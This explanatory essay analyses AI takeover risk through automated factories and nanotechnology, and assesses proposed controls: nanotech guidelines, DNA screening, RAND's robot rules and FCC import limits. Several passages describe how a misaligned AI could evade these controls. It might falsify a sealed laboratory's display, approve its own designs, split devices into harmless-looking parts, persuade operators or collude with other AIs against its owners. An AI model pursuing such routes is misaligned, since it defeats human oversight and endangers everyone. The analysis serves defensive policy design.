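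In 2026, armies still need soldiers and arms plants still need suppliers. As long as automated industry relies heavily on outside inputs, a ruler who no longer needs workers at home may still need chips or motors from abroad. A commentary in China-US Focus predicts that competition over humanoid robots will be between production networks spanning several countries rather than between single states or companies. It adds that existing political divisions could split these networks into separate supply chains, which would leave fewer outsiders able to cut off a ruler.

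### Rivalry between states

The idea that automated production could destabilise relations between states is older than most of the literature on AI takeover. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the late 1990s, Mark Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate because a state gained little by building somewhat more of them. But if self-copying factories could double every 15 minutes, a state that started one generation late would have about half as many weapons as its rival. A lead of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so each side would feel pressure to start first. The build-up could exhaust the available materials and energy within hours.

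Gubrud thought the situation would remain unstable after both sides had armed. In the oceans and in space, the two forces would mix, and opposing weapons would be closer together as their numbers grew. The victim of an attack could respond no faster than a signal could travel, so an attacker who struck everywhere at once would gain a larger advantage as the area became more crowded.

He also argued that AI could create much the same problem without nanotechnology. In his view, people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted being herded into wars. A fully automated system of arms production and warfare could act "without delay or resistance". It might also be able to copy itself, though probably much more slowly than a nanofactory.

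The slower pace greatly reduces the pressure to strike first. With a doubling time of 15 minutes, a state that hesitated for an hour would fall behind by a factor of 16. With a doubling time of a year, a month's hesitation would put its rival only about 6 per cent ahead. Diplomats would have time to negotiate, although a state that waited for several years would still fall far behind.

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If L is the length of the lead and T is the doubling time, the leader's advantage is:

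R = 2^(L/T)

A two-year lead gives a ratio of 4 when T is one year, about 2.5 when it is 18 months and 1.6 when it is three years. The formula assumes the two countries start with equally large automated industries. China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025. If their automated industries started in that proportion, a two-year American lead would still leave the US with less than half China's output.

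#### When a lead grows

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes, however, that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, so a fourfold advantage stays fourfold no matter how long the growth continues. That advantage increases only if the growth rate rises over time.

For example, suppose two countries have the same output, and one starts growing two years before the other. In each, output takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Three years after the leader starts, it produces four times as much as the follower. After four and a half years it produces about 11 times as much, and after five and a quarter years about 45 times as much.

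Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard. That country could then dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. The argument is economic and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in an industrial explosion even if they lost the race to build advanced AI. One possible advantage is that they could hold down consumption and reinvest more of their output. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, so it would grow eightfold in five years. An economy that reinvests everything doubles roughly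 every year and would grow about 32-fold over the same period.

One idea is that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. Size alone can't guarantee such a lead, since India's economy is several times as large as Switzerland's, but India isn't decades ahead in technology. The idea is more plausible if the larger economy also has better AI and spends much of its extra output on research.

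### Nuclear weapons and copying

A country with four times as many factories as its rival could still lose its cities to a nuclear strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its opponents but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance. Having four times as many drones might provide subnuclear dominance, but a strategic monopoly would require something like a way to track every missile submarine, or a missile defence that could stop almost every missile.

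Mass production could help with missile defence, and Gubrud imagined that self-copying machines could also dig shelters for a whole population. But he doubted that any country would ever get a large enough lead. He thought politicians would probably not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and that a threatened state could build tens of thousands more warheads in about a decade with ordinary technology. This is a strong objection to the idea that one country could conquer the world simply by producing more. It applies less to countries without nuclear weapons, and not at all to people whose own government turns against them.

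Rivals could also copy the leader. Chan and colleagues say the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate that openly available AI models trail the best closed ones by four months. If factory output doubled every year and rivals were also four months behind, the leader would produce only about 26 per cent more than they did. Factories would probably take longer to copy than software, though, because rivals would have to build them as well as learn how they work.

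A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would become much harder once AIs did all the sensitive research, because there would be no human employees to leak secrets or spy. This is more convincing for software than for factories, because satellites can photograph a new steelworks and foreign engineers can take apart an exported robot. The commenter also assumes that nobody attacks the leading country or imposes a very strict trade embargo on it.

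*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would sabotage any rival's project that threatened to give it dominance, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage could discourage a state from seeking dominance, but it could also lead the state to hide or rush its project. Rivals would have a reason to act early, if they planned to act at all, because thousands of automated factories would be much harder to disable than a few data centres.

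### Government and corporate ownership

Whether a government or a company owns the factories would affect how easily somebody could misuse them. The table roughly compares the two cases for a democracy.

| | Government owner | Corporate owner |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Can classify the plant and prosecute people who leak | Can protect trade secrets, but deals with customers, suppliers and tax inspectors |
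| Legal checks | Constitution, courts, legislature and elections | Criminal law, regulators, courts and shareholders |
| Incentives | Security, prestige and staying in office | Profit, which usually means selling things people want |
| Who could stop a misuse | Officials, officers, judges and voters | The state, as well as employees and directors |

A company trying to seize power is easier to stop while the state is stronger than it is, because police can arrest its directors and the army can occupy its plants. This protection would weaken if the company also supplied the army's robots and the software that ran them. The secret loyalties described in *AI-enabled coups* would be most useful to a company in that position.

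Misuse by a government is harder to stop because the government already commands the police and the army. The people best placed to refuse an illegal order are often the officials and officers whom automation would replace. A ruler could also order robots for a purpose that looks legitimate, such as border security, and later use them against the parliament.

Companies may be the bigger concern early on, when fewer outsiders are watching them. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either cover AI companies' internal research inadequately or don't specify what they must report. But they also warn that a government could abuse its powers over AI development by slowing down every company except a favoured one. If the head of that company and the head of government worked together, neither would check the other.

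A legislature could require AI systems in government to follow the law, and an army could keep human crews on the weapons that guard the capital. Chan and colleagues also suggest giving citizens AI that could help them detect and challenge abuses by the state. But they stress that safeguards can take years to establish, so they would come too late if work began only after the dangerous capabilities arrived.

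### Why restricting access can concentrate power

Measures against AI takeover often reduce the number of people who can use a dangerous technology. This can make a coup easier, because the few who keep access have fewer rivals.

Suppose that each owner of a powerful automated factory had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of it to a misaligned AI, and that these chances were independent. With 50 owners, there would be about a 40 per cent chance each year that at least one of them lost control. With a single owner, the chance would be only 1 per cent, but nobody else would have a comparable factory if that owner tried to seize power. With five owners, the chance would be about 5 per cent, and if one of them tried to seize power, the other four could oppose it.

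These numbers are invented, but they show why a small group of independent owners might be safer than either extreme. But the owners would have to be independent in practice. If all five used the same AI model, one flaw could give a misaligned AI control of all their factories. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would limit the damage from a secret loyalty or a shared flaw.

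Having several owners also helps only if they have time to respond to one another. If factories doubled every year and one of five owners began a dangerous build-up, the other four would probably notice and could match it. If nanofactories doubled every hour, an owner with a one-day head start would have nearly 17 million times as many as the others, who might not be able to catch up. The case for restricting access is therefore strongest for nanofactories, but they are also the most dangerous facilities to leave in one person's hands.

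Preventing human coups could also remove one route to AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to attempt a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it at the same time.

An AI that refused illegal orders would be useful against human coups, but it would have to be able to disobey the person in charge. That ability could make an AI takeover easier if the AI's judgement were bad. Its designers would have to make it refuse to carry out a coup without making it resist people who wanted to correct it or switch it off.

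## Controls proposed for nanotechnology

Drexler proposed the first detailed controls on nanotechnology in 1986, in *Engines of Creation*. He worried about AI systems displacing people, but most later proposals were designed to stop careless engineers, terrorists or hostile governments. A misaligned AI would differ from these opponents because it might design the machines, run the laboratory that contains them or persuade the staff to release them.

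The table lists the main proposals. Only the last one is in use, and it covers DNA.

| Control | What it restricts | Who would enforce it | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers | What leaves the laboratory, and what machines outside can make | The government or alliance that first builds assemblers | Accidents and theft |
| Design guidelines | How machines copy themselves, and who gets the tools to develop them | Mostly the developers | Accidents and some misuse |
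| Broadcast instructions | Copying without a signal from outside | Whoever runs the transmitter | Runaway copying |
| Restricted nanofactories | Which products each factory can make | An international body | Misuse by owners |
| Moratorium on free-living replicators | Physical experiments | Governments | Gray goo |
| Arms control | Military uses | Governments, by treaty | Rival states |
| Screening of DNA orders | Sales of dangerous sequences | DNA suppliers | People seeking pathogens or toxins |

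### Gray goo

Gray goo would consist of free-living machines that turn plants, animals and other natural material into more machines. Freitas and Merkle trace fears of runaway self-copying machines back to writers of the 1910s. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated what would slow down self-replicating nanomachines. He assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds. With no other limits, the descendants of one machine could use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours.

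In practice, self-replicating machines starting from one place would need about a month to spread across the Earth on the wind. They might also run short of materials. Existing designs for diamond-like machines use far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat is a more general limit on how fast such machines could spread. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would give off about 100 megajoules, so converting all living things into machines would release about 1.2 × 10²³ joules. Doing this in a day would heat the Earth about 11 times as strongly as the sunlight it absorbs. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined.

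That conclusion is probably too optimistic. The 20-month figure assumes a roughly steady rate of destruction. If the machines kept doubling for the whole 20 months, they would double every five or six days, and their heat would reach the same threshold only about five weeks before the end. Freitas also considers solar-powered machines that float in the air and block sunlight. These would take only about three and a half hours to go from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight to blocking all of it, although sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. His analysis is good evidence that people would eventually notice gray goo, but weaker evidence that they would have time to stop it.

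Freitas thought such machines were very unlikely to arise purely by accident, because they would be hard to design. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators, infrared satellites to look for unexplained heat, and a long-term research programme on defences.

His moratorium exempts computer simulations, which makes sense for human researchers because a simulated replicator can't escape. But a misaligned AI might do most of its design work in simulation, and the moratorium wouldn't affect the AI until it needed a physical test. The satellites would be useful whether a human or an AI had designed the machines.

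### Why a nanofactory would not need free-living machines

In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanofactories could multiply without any machine that could survive outdoors. A factory's machines can make parts for another factory without moving around, finding their own fuel or carrying a complete set of plans. Machine tools in a workshop can likewise make parts for more machine tools, though they can't run on their own outdoors.

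Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, cites this paper and makes a similar comparison, writing that a machine taken out of a nanofactory would be as harmless as a light bulb without a socket.

Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should prohibit free-living replicators, since manufacturers would have little reason to want them. They were more concerned about ordinary weapons made in nanofactories, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding.

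The argument works well against accidental gray goo, because a company that wants to make cheap computers has no reason to design machines that run on grass. It works less well against a misaligned AI, which might benefit from machines that could find their own fuel and materials if it were trying to stop depending on people. The AI might not need such machines, though, if people kept supplying its nanofactories with chemicals and electricity.

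### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

Drexler expected a government or group of governments to control whoever built the first assemblers. He wanted this "leading force" to share the benefits without giving everyone a machine that could make anything.

Most people would use limited assemblers, which would make only the products they were programmed to make. Some would be unable to copy themselves, and others would stop after a fixed number of copies. A limit on copying could be very effective. If a counter allowed 40 doublings, one machine could become about a trillion, but at the size Freitas assumed, all of them together would weigh only about two milligrams.

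Scientists would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler proposed sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb. The workspace, no wider than a human hair, would sit inside layers of sensors and a diamond shell. If anyone tried to break in, a charge would destroy the contents. Foresight Institute's *Safety Accidents and Abuse* points out that a centimetre-thick wall around a micron-sized machine would be like a wall kilometres thick around a person.

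One proposed control is a sealed laboratory that information could leave but objects could not, so researchers could build even dangerous replicators inside it. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the useful designs outside the laboratory.

This would protect well against a careless chemist or a thief, if engineers could build it. But a misaligned AI may need information most. It could run thousands of experiments in the laboratory that would attract attention elsewhere, then use the results outside it.

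The danger would be greater if the AI ran the laboratory. In Drexler's design, a computer inside the laboratory moves the real molecules and shows the researcher a simulated picture of them. An AI that controlled this computer could falsify the picture. Reviewers would need measurements from instruments the AI didn't control, and even then the AI might persuade them to approve a dangerous design.

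Drexler also suggested destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made, to slow down anyone trying to repeat the work. This would do little to slow an AI that had taken part in the original work.

#### Active shields

Drexler called these measures delaying tactics. He thought that somebody would eventually build dangerous replicators, and that the lasting defence would be an "active shield" of tiny machines that hunted them as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

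He accepted that a shield would be much harder to design than a replicator. He proposed using automated engineering systems that would work a million times as fast as people. With a one-year lead, the defenders could do the equivalent of a million years of engineering.

A shield designed this way would give a misaligned AI a major opportunity, because people would be asking it to fill the world with machines whose design they couldn't fully verify. Drexler answers that AI systems can check one another, much as branches of government do. But he also says of engineering in general that a dozen spare parts are useless if they all share a fatal design error. The AI systems might also cooperate against their owners.

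### The Foresight Guidelines and broadcast instructions

In February 1999, Drexler, Merkle and ten others met in Monterey, California, to draft rules for nanotechnology research. The version the Foresight Institute published in 2000 prohibits artificial replicators that can copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. It recommends safeguards including expiry dates, records of each copy, and dependence on a "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature.

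Machines that carry their own plans should also encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. Bacteria can evolve because many small changes to their genes don't kill them, but a machine with a scrambled plan would stop working before it could evolve.

Another proposed control is to build self-replicating machines that don't store their own plans. In the "broadcast architecture" that Merkle described in the 1990s, an external computer sends each instruction to all the machines, which carry it out and wait for the next one. The machines stop copying themselves if the signal stops. Jacobstein recommends encrypting these instructions as well.

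Under the Guidelines, developers would mostly regulate themselves. Those who complied might pay less for insurance, and only organisations that had agreed to the rules would get the tools to develop new machines. Later versions might involve surprise inspections and legal penalties.

Supporters cite the 1970s US rules on recombinant DNA, which many privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. This is encouraging evidence about how researchers who want their colleagues' approval would behave, but much weaker evidence about a developer with something to hide.

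The Guidelines don't discuss AI systems as designers or operators. If a misaligned AI designed the machines, it could leave out a safeguard or hide a spare copy of the plans. Inspectors would have to examine the finished machines, because the drawings might be false. If the AI ran the transmitter, broadcasting would make its task easier by letting it command every machine at once.

Broadcast instructions would be more useful if people kept the transmitter and encryption keys on a system separate from the AI. They could then stop the machines by cutting the signal, even if the AI had designed them, unless it had secretly made them able to run without the signal. The AI could still try to persuade the operators to leave the signal on, so it would be safer if several people could each cut it independently.

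### Restricted nanofactories under international control

Phoenix also helped found the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research and advocacy group. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) propose a fairly large, self-contained nanofactory under central control. They argue that it would pose no inherent danger and that people could use it widely. For example, a home nanofactory might make a water filter but not run a design the authorities hadn't approved.

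The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) proposes an international body to oversee the technology. The body would have to protect commercial rights, security, and people's freedom to invent things and give them away. Treder, the group's executive director, said such a body might take 20 years to create and that the technology could arrive sooner. As of 2026, neither a nanofactory nor such a body exists.

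The factories would be only as safe as the decisions about what they could make, so "no inherent danger" is too strong. If inventors submitted 100,000 designs a day and a reviewer could check ten a day, the body would need 10,000 reviewers. It would probably use AI to check most of the designs. A misaligned AI might then be able to design a product and approve it, or divide a dangerous device into parts that each looked harmless.

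Central control would also be a tempting target. An AI that persuaded a few senior officials, or took over the approval system, might be able to use every nanofactory in the world. The officials could abuse that power themselves.

### Arms control

A treaty could limit military uses of nanotechnology without banning nanofactories. Jacobstein argues that molecular nanotechnology is more like chemistry than like chemical weapons, so treating the whole field as a weapon would be a mistake. Governments could instead add particular weapons to existing treaties, which might not cover them now. The participants in the Foresight workshop didn't endorse any specific treaty.

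The physicist Jürgen Altmann made a more concrete proposal in his 2006 book *Military Nanotechnology*. He wanted to ban mobile robots smaller than about 20 to 50 centimetres, with few exceptions. Inspectors could enforce this rule by measuring a robot, without having to find out how it was made.

Other limits would be much harder to verify. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but nanofactories could use carbon, and a dangerous replicator would be too small to see. Drexler thought inspectors would need constant access to the other side's laboratories. He pointed out that countries willing to allow this would already be cooperating so closely that they might as well develop the technology together.

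A misaligned AI wouldn't be bound by a treaty and wouldn't fear sanctions. Inspections could still expose a laboratory it was using, but only if the inspectors could examine equipment and records without relying on the AI. A treaty might also help indirectly by making governments less likely to rush nanotechnology projects and hand control of them to AI.

### Screening of DNA orders and laboratory customers

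In Yudkowsky's story, the AI gets its first molecules from commercial suppliers. Many companies that make DNA already screen their orders, although they do it to prevent biological attacks. They compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If something looks suspicious, they ask what the DNA is for and may refuse the order. The members of the main industry group have agreed to common screening standards, and estimate that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity.

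In the United States, a 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. It was due to cover shorter pieces of DNA from October 2026. But in May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. American screening was still largely voluntary at the start of 2026, as it was under Britain's 2024 guidance. By then, the European Commission and a bipartisan pair of US senators had proposed making it compulsory.

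The 2024 framework covers DNA sellers and makers of machines that print DNA. It wasn't written for remotely operated laboratories, which mostly decide for themselves how to check their customers. These laboratories may deserve as much attention as DNA sellers and machine makers, because they let customers test designs without touching any equipment.

Screening would probably do little against an AI that designed molecular machines, because a new kind of protein machine need not resemble any known pathogen or toxin. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software often missed even known toxins once AI had redesigned them. After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The researchers could improve it because they knew which toxins to look for, but nobody has a list of dangerous nanomachines.

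Customer checks might be more useful. Careful checks would stop an AI that invented a fake customer. They would be less effective if the AI persuaded a real scientist to place the order, since the scientist would have a genuine address and a plausible reason. An AI that already ran a trusted laboratory could order through the laboratory's account.

Suppliers and laboratories could make it harder for an AI to use their services to develop nanotechnology by requiring a named person to understand and take responsibility for each project. They could also share records of suspicious orders, because a company that sees only its own orders may miss a pattern across several suppliers. In the fastest scenarios, though, an AI would place so few orders that there might be no pattern to find.

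### Mirror bacteria as a precedent

Scientists have recently called for restraint on mirror bacteria, another self-copying technology that doesn't exist yet. Most molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known bacteria build their proteins from the same form, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies might also be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that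 creating mirror bacteria would take at least a decade. They asked funders not to support attempts to do so, but didn't object to work on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs.

Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves, so their example is good evidence that researchers can give up an interesting goal before anyone proves that it is possible. But mirror bacteria are easier to give up than nanofactories. They would have few uses that simpler mirror molecules couldn't serve, and creating a living cell is a fairly clear point to stop before. Nanofactories, by contrast, might make almost everything cheaper, and many useful kinds of chemistry are also steps towards building them.

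The precedent therefore supports a ban on free-living replicators better than a ban on nanofactories. Like mirror bacteria, free-living replicators could be extremely dangerous, and few manufacturers would need them. A misaligned AI might not care about its scientific reputation, so a ban would restrain it mainly by denying it money, staff and equipment.

### Relinquishment and other objections

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that people should give up technologies that were too dangerous, including self-replicating nanotechnology, and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium.

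According to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), the campaign group ETC wanted to halt all nanotechnology research, including work on ordinary nanomaterials, until its safety issues had been dealt with.

Freitas and Merkle think attempts to block molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous. They argue that a ban would fail and would mainly slow responsible groups working on defences. The Foresight Institute warns that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

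Violations of a ban on nanotechnology would be a serious problem if one violator could overwhelm everyone else. Voluntary guidelines have the same problem, since a few people could ignore them just as easily. An imperfectly enforced ban could still be useful if it delayed the technology by ten years and people spent that time on AI safety. Drexler opposed a general ban but accepted that there was a case for selective delay.

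Joy worried that a global defensive shield of nanomachines might attack living things, like an immune system that turns on the body. Jacobstein accepts that someone could reprogram a shield to do this. If the main threat is a misaligned AI, building a shield early could make matters worse.

#### Verification

Drexler thought a worldwide ban would be almost impossible to verify. Biochemistry leads towards nanotechnology in small steps, with no obvious place to stop, and a hidden laboratory could be very small.

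This is less of a problem at present because few groups have the equipment for experiments like the Canadian ones. Governments could require less than a ban on the whole field by asking suppliers and laboratories to report work on tools that build other tools. This much narrower rule would become harder to enforce if protein chemistry provided an easier route to such tools, or if an AI could learn most of what it needed from simulations.

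#### Black markets

If legal nanofactories made only approved products, some people would want unrestricted factories. A black market in these could grow quickly, because each factory might be able to make another. If copying took a day, one unrestricted factory could become more than 1,000 in ten days.

Drexler proposed making the safe machines so useful that few people would bother to steal or develop unsafe ones. This would probably reduce ordinary crime. It would do less to stop an AI or a government that wanted something the safe machines couldn't make, and a single unlocked factory might be enough to make it. Restrictions would work better if legal factories couldn't make the parts for an unlocked one, although that would also slow the spread of the factories' benefits.

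#### Rules for a machine that may never exist

Nanofactories may be impossible, so detailed rules for them could waste effort and discourage harmless research. Jacobstein acknowledges that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation made the Guidelines harder to accept. The safeguards in the Guidelines also assume particular kinds of machine, and a real nanofactory might be quite different.

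Supporters of early controls usually argue that treaties and institutions take years to create, while the technology could arrive suddenly. This justifies planning, but only weakly supports setting up an international agency now. Governments could agree in advance to begin formal regulation once someone demonstrated a molecular tool that could build another working tool. In the meantime, they could improve customer screening and restrict free-living replicators at little cost. The main weakness of waiting for a demonstration is that an AI working in secret might not reveal that it had built such a tool.

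## Controls proposed for robots and automated factories

Nanofactories are hypothetical, but robots and machine tools are already on sale, and governments regulate them. Most of the rules are meant to protect workers, keep precision machinery away from hostile armies or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and they do little about an AI that takes over a factory. RAND researchers have made the most detailed proposal that takes this danger into account.

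### RAND's framework

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee. A company that brings a robot into a building gives it access to the people and equipment inside, and anyone who hijacks the robot gets the same access. A criminal might use one robot to stalk somebody, while a hostile state or a misaligned AI might exploit a flaw shared by millions of robots to control them all at once. Repairs could then be slow, because robots might already have replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work.

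The framework has three layers. The first is safe design. A robot should cope with damage and software faults, and if it can no longer work, it should move out of the way, such as to the side of a road, and wait there. People should monitor hazardous operations at crucial points. The second layer is security against tampering and hacking, because a robot that handles every ordinary fault well may still fail when somebody attacks it. The third layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and outright bans.

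Vermeer and colleagues also list example rules for mobile robots. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The first two columns of the table summarise the rules, and the third is an assessment of where each would be weakest against a misaligned AI.

| Rule | Purpose | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in robot controllers | Limits robots to narrow software for tasks such as navigation | An AGI may still write the narrow software |
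| No AGI may write or download a controller without human authorisation and supervision | Stops an AI from reprogramming robots | People may approve code they don't understand |
| No wireless signals except from authorised sources | Prevents hijacking during operation | The AI may run the authorised source |
| Updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations, while the robot is at rest | Keeps out malicious code and avoids faults in mid-task | The official update may be malicious |
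| Limits on speed, reach and force | Prevents injuries | Much harmful work needs little force |
| A secure channel for human controllers | Lets people steer robots away from hazards | An AI could steal or misuse the controllers' credentials |
| Receivers for keep-away signals | Keeps robots out of places such as oil refineries | Altered software could ignore the signal |
| Safe-shutdown receivers | Stops faulty robots without hurting anyone | An attacker could shut down robots that people rely on |
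| A beacon that broadcasts location and status | Shows that an approaching robot is harmless | A hijacked robot could broadcast a false status |

The ban on AGI in controllers would be hard to apply because there is no agreed test for AGI. A regulator would need something easier to measure, such as the computing power inside the robot.

That ban also depends on the rule about wireless signals, because an AI in a data centre could steer a robot by radio even if the robot's own computer were too weak to run an advanced AI. The wireless rule wouldn't be enough alone either, since a robot that accepted no radio signals might carry the AI on board. Under both restrictions, robots could do only what their narrow software prepared them for. This would be a large sacrifice, because manufacturers hope to sell humanoids on their ability to learn new jobs.

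Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor and connected by cable, so the wireless rules would matter less in a factory than on a street, and the rules on who may write and update the controllers would matter more.

#### Least functionality and bans

Vermeer and colleagues apply the cybersecurity principle of least functionality to robots. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and anyone who wants to add more should have to justify it. A hacked robot vacuum has no hands, so it can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

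In a factory, the same principle would favour lines that make one product over lines that can make almost anything. This would reduce the generality that makes a factory useful to a power-seeking AI, but it would also make the factory less valuable to its owner, who may have paid extra for a line that can change products quickly.

Restrictions could vary with the setting. Vermeer and colleagues would allow robot vacuums in homes and offices with few rules, but would ban them from military command centres and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved. They would also ban weaponised, AGI-enabled robots in every civilian setting.

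They also suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits didn't justify the extreme risks. Of their proposals, this one applies most directly to factories. The ban would be easy to evade if the law required only some human involvement, because a chemical company could employ one person to press a button between production and delivery.

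#### Doubts about enforcement and cost

Vermeer and colleagues warn that legitimate companies might obey the letter of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that malicious ones would ignore it. They also doubt that inspections could keep up with the number of robots.

Random checks could find common violations with fairly few inspections. If 1 per cent of robots broke a rule, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But if only one robot in 100,000 broke the rule, inspectors would need to examine about 300,000 for the same chance. They would also have to recognise the violation, which could be difficult if it was in the software.

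The economic objection may be harder to answer. Most of the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues conclude that all or nearly all comprehensive restrictions would put a country's competitiveness at risk. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

Other experts have similar doubts about regulation of AI in general. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They were not very optimistic that the measures were feasible. The specialists answered in early 2025, before the incidents of 2026 made governments and companies take the problem more seriously.

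Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to set up a robot regulator soon, similar to the agencies that oversee aviation, because designs and standards are easier to change while there are few advanced robots than once millions of people depend on them. *Embodied AI* (2025) adds that better software could improve robots quickly, leaving less time to act. It also points out that AI-controlled robots developed out of traditional robotics, so regulators can build on existing rules.

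The framework works best against hijacking. If a company chooses to put an AI in charge of its factories, the AI is an authorised user, and most of the nine rules would allow its instructions.

### Export controls on machine tools and 3D printers

Governments have restricted exports of advanced machine tools for decades. Countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement decide which ones to control mainly by how precisely they cut and how many directions they can move in at once. The most capable machines can make missile parts as well as jet-engine blades, so manufacturers need a licence to export them. In September 2024, the United States extended its controls to certain metal 3D printers that monitor and correct their own work, but not to the plastic printers that hobbyists use. The EU added 3D printing machines to its own list in 2025.

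Some Japanese manufacturers also fit their machine tools with sensors that lock the machine if anybody moves it without permission. This improves on a paper licence because it keeps working after the sale. But the sensor only detects movement, so it can't detect whether an AI has started using the machine to make something else.

Export controls were designed to keep a hostile army from getting the few very precise parts it needs, and they suit that purpose. They would do little to stop an AI that used ordinary machines below the legal threshold, or machines already in the country where it needed them.

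### American restrictions on foreign robots

The United States went much further in 2026 by restricting which robots companies could import. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the country. On 28 July, it added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. According to the FCC (2026), new models generally can't get authorisation, but shops may keep selling models that already have it, and people may keep the robots they own. Federal agencies can still buy the robots.

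The restriction applies to robots made in any foreign country, though news reports often describe it as a ban on Chinese robots. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that a robot can be exempt only if it is made in an American factory and American components make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its parts. That figure rises to 75 per cent in 2029. China loses the most because its companies accounted for 90 per cent of worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025, according to Liu (2026), in *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*.

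American officials worried that foreign intelligence services could use the robots to spy or take control of them remotely. Two cases gave good evidence that this was possible. Somebody gained access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes (National Law Review, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*). Security researchers also took complete control of several models from the Chinese company Unitree and found that the attack could spread wirelessly to nearby robots (The Hacker News, *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks*, 2026). These cases support RAND's concern about flaws that many robots share, but they are weaker evidence for a rule based on origin, since American robots can have shared flaws too.

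The rule also leaves out most factory robots. It covers machines that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense their surroundings and connect to a network. It can cover robot vacuums and lawnmowers, but it exempts fixed industrial arms. A company could therefore import thousands of new foreign robot arms for an automated factory without breaking the rule.

#### Approvals, waivers and updates

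Foreign manufacturers can apply for conditional approval from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. They have to describe their ownership and supply chains and submit a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists approvals up to late October, including one for a robotic floor cleaner and one for all of a South Korean company's automated guided vehicles. The FCC also gave Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing particular guided vehicles in its American chip plants, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports*.

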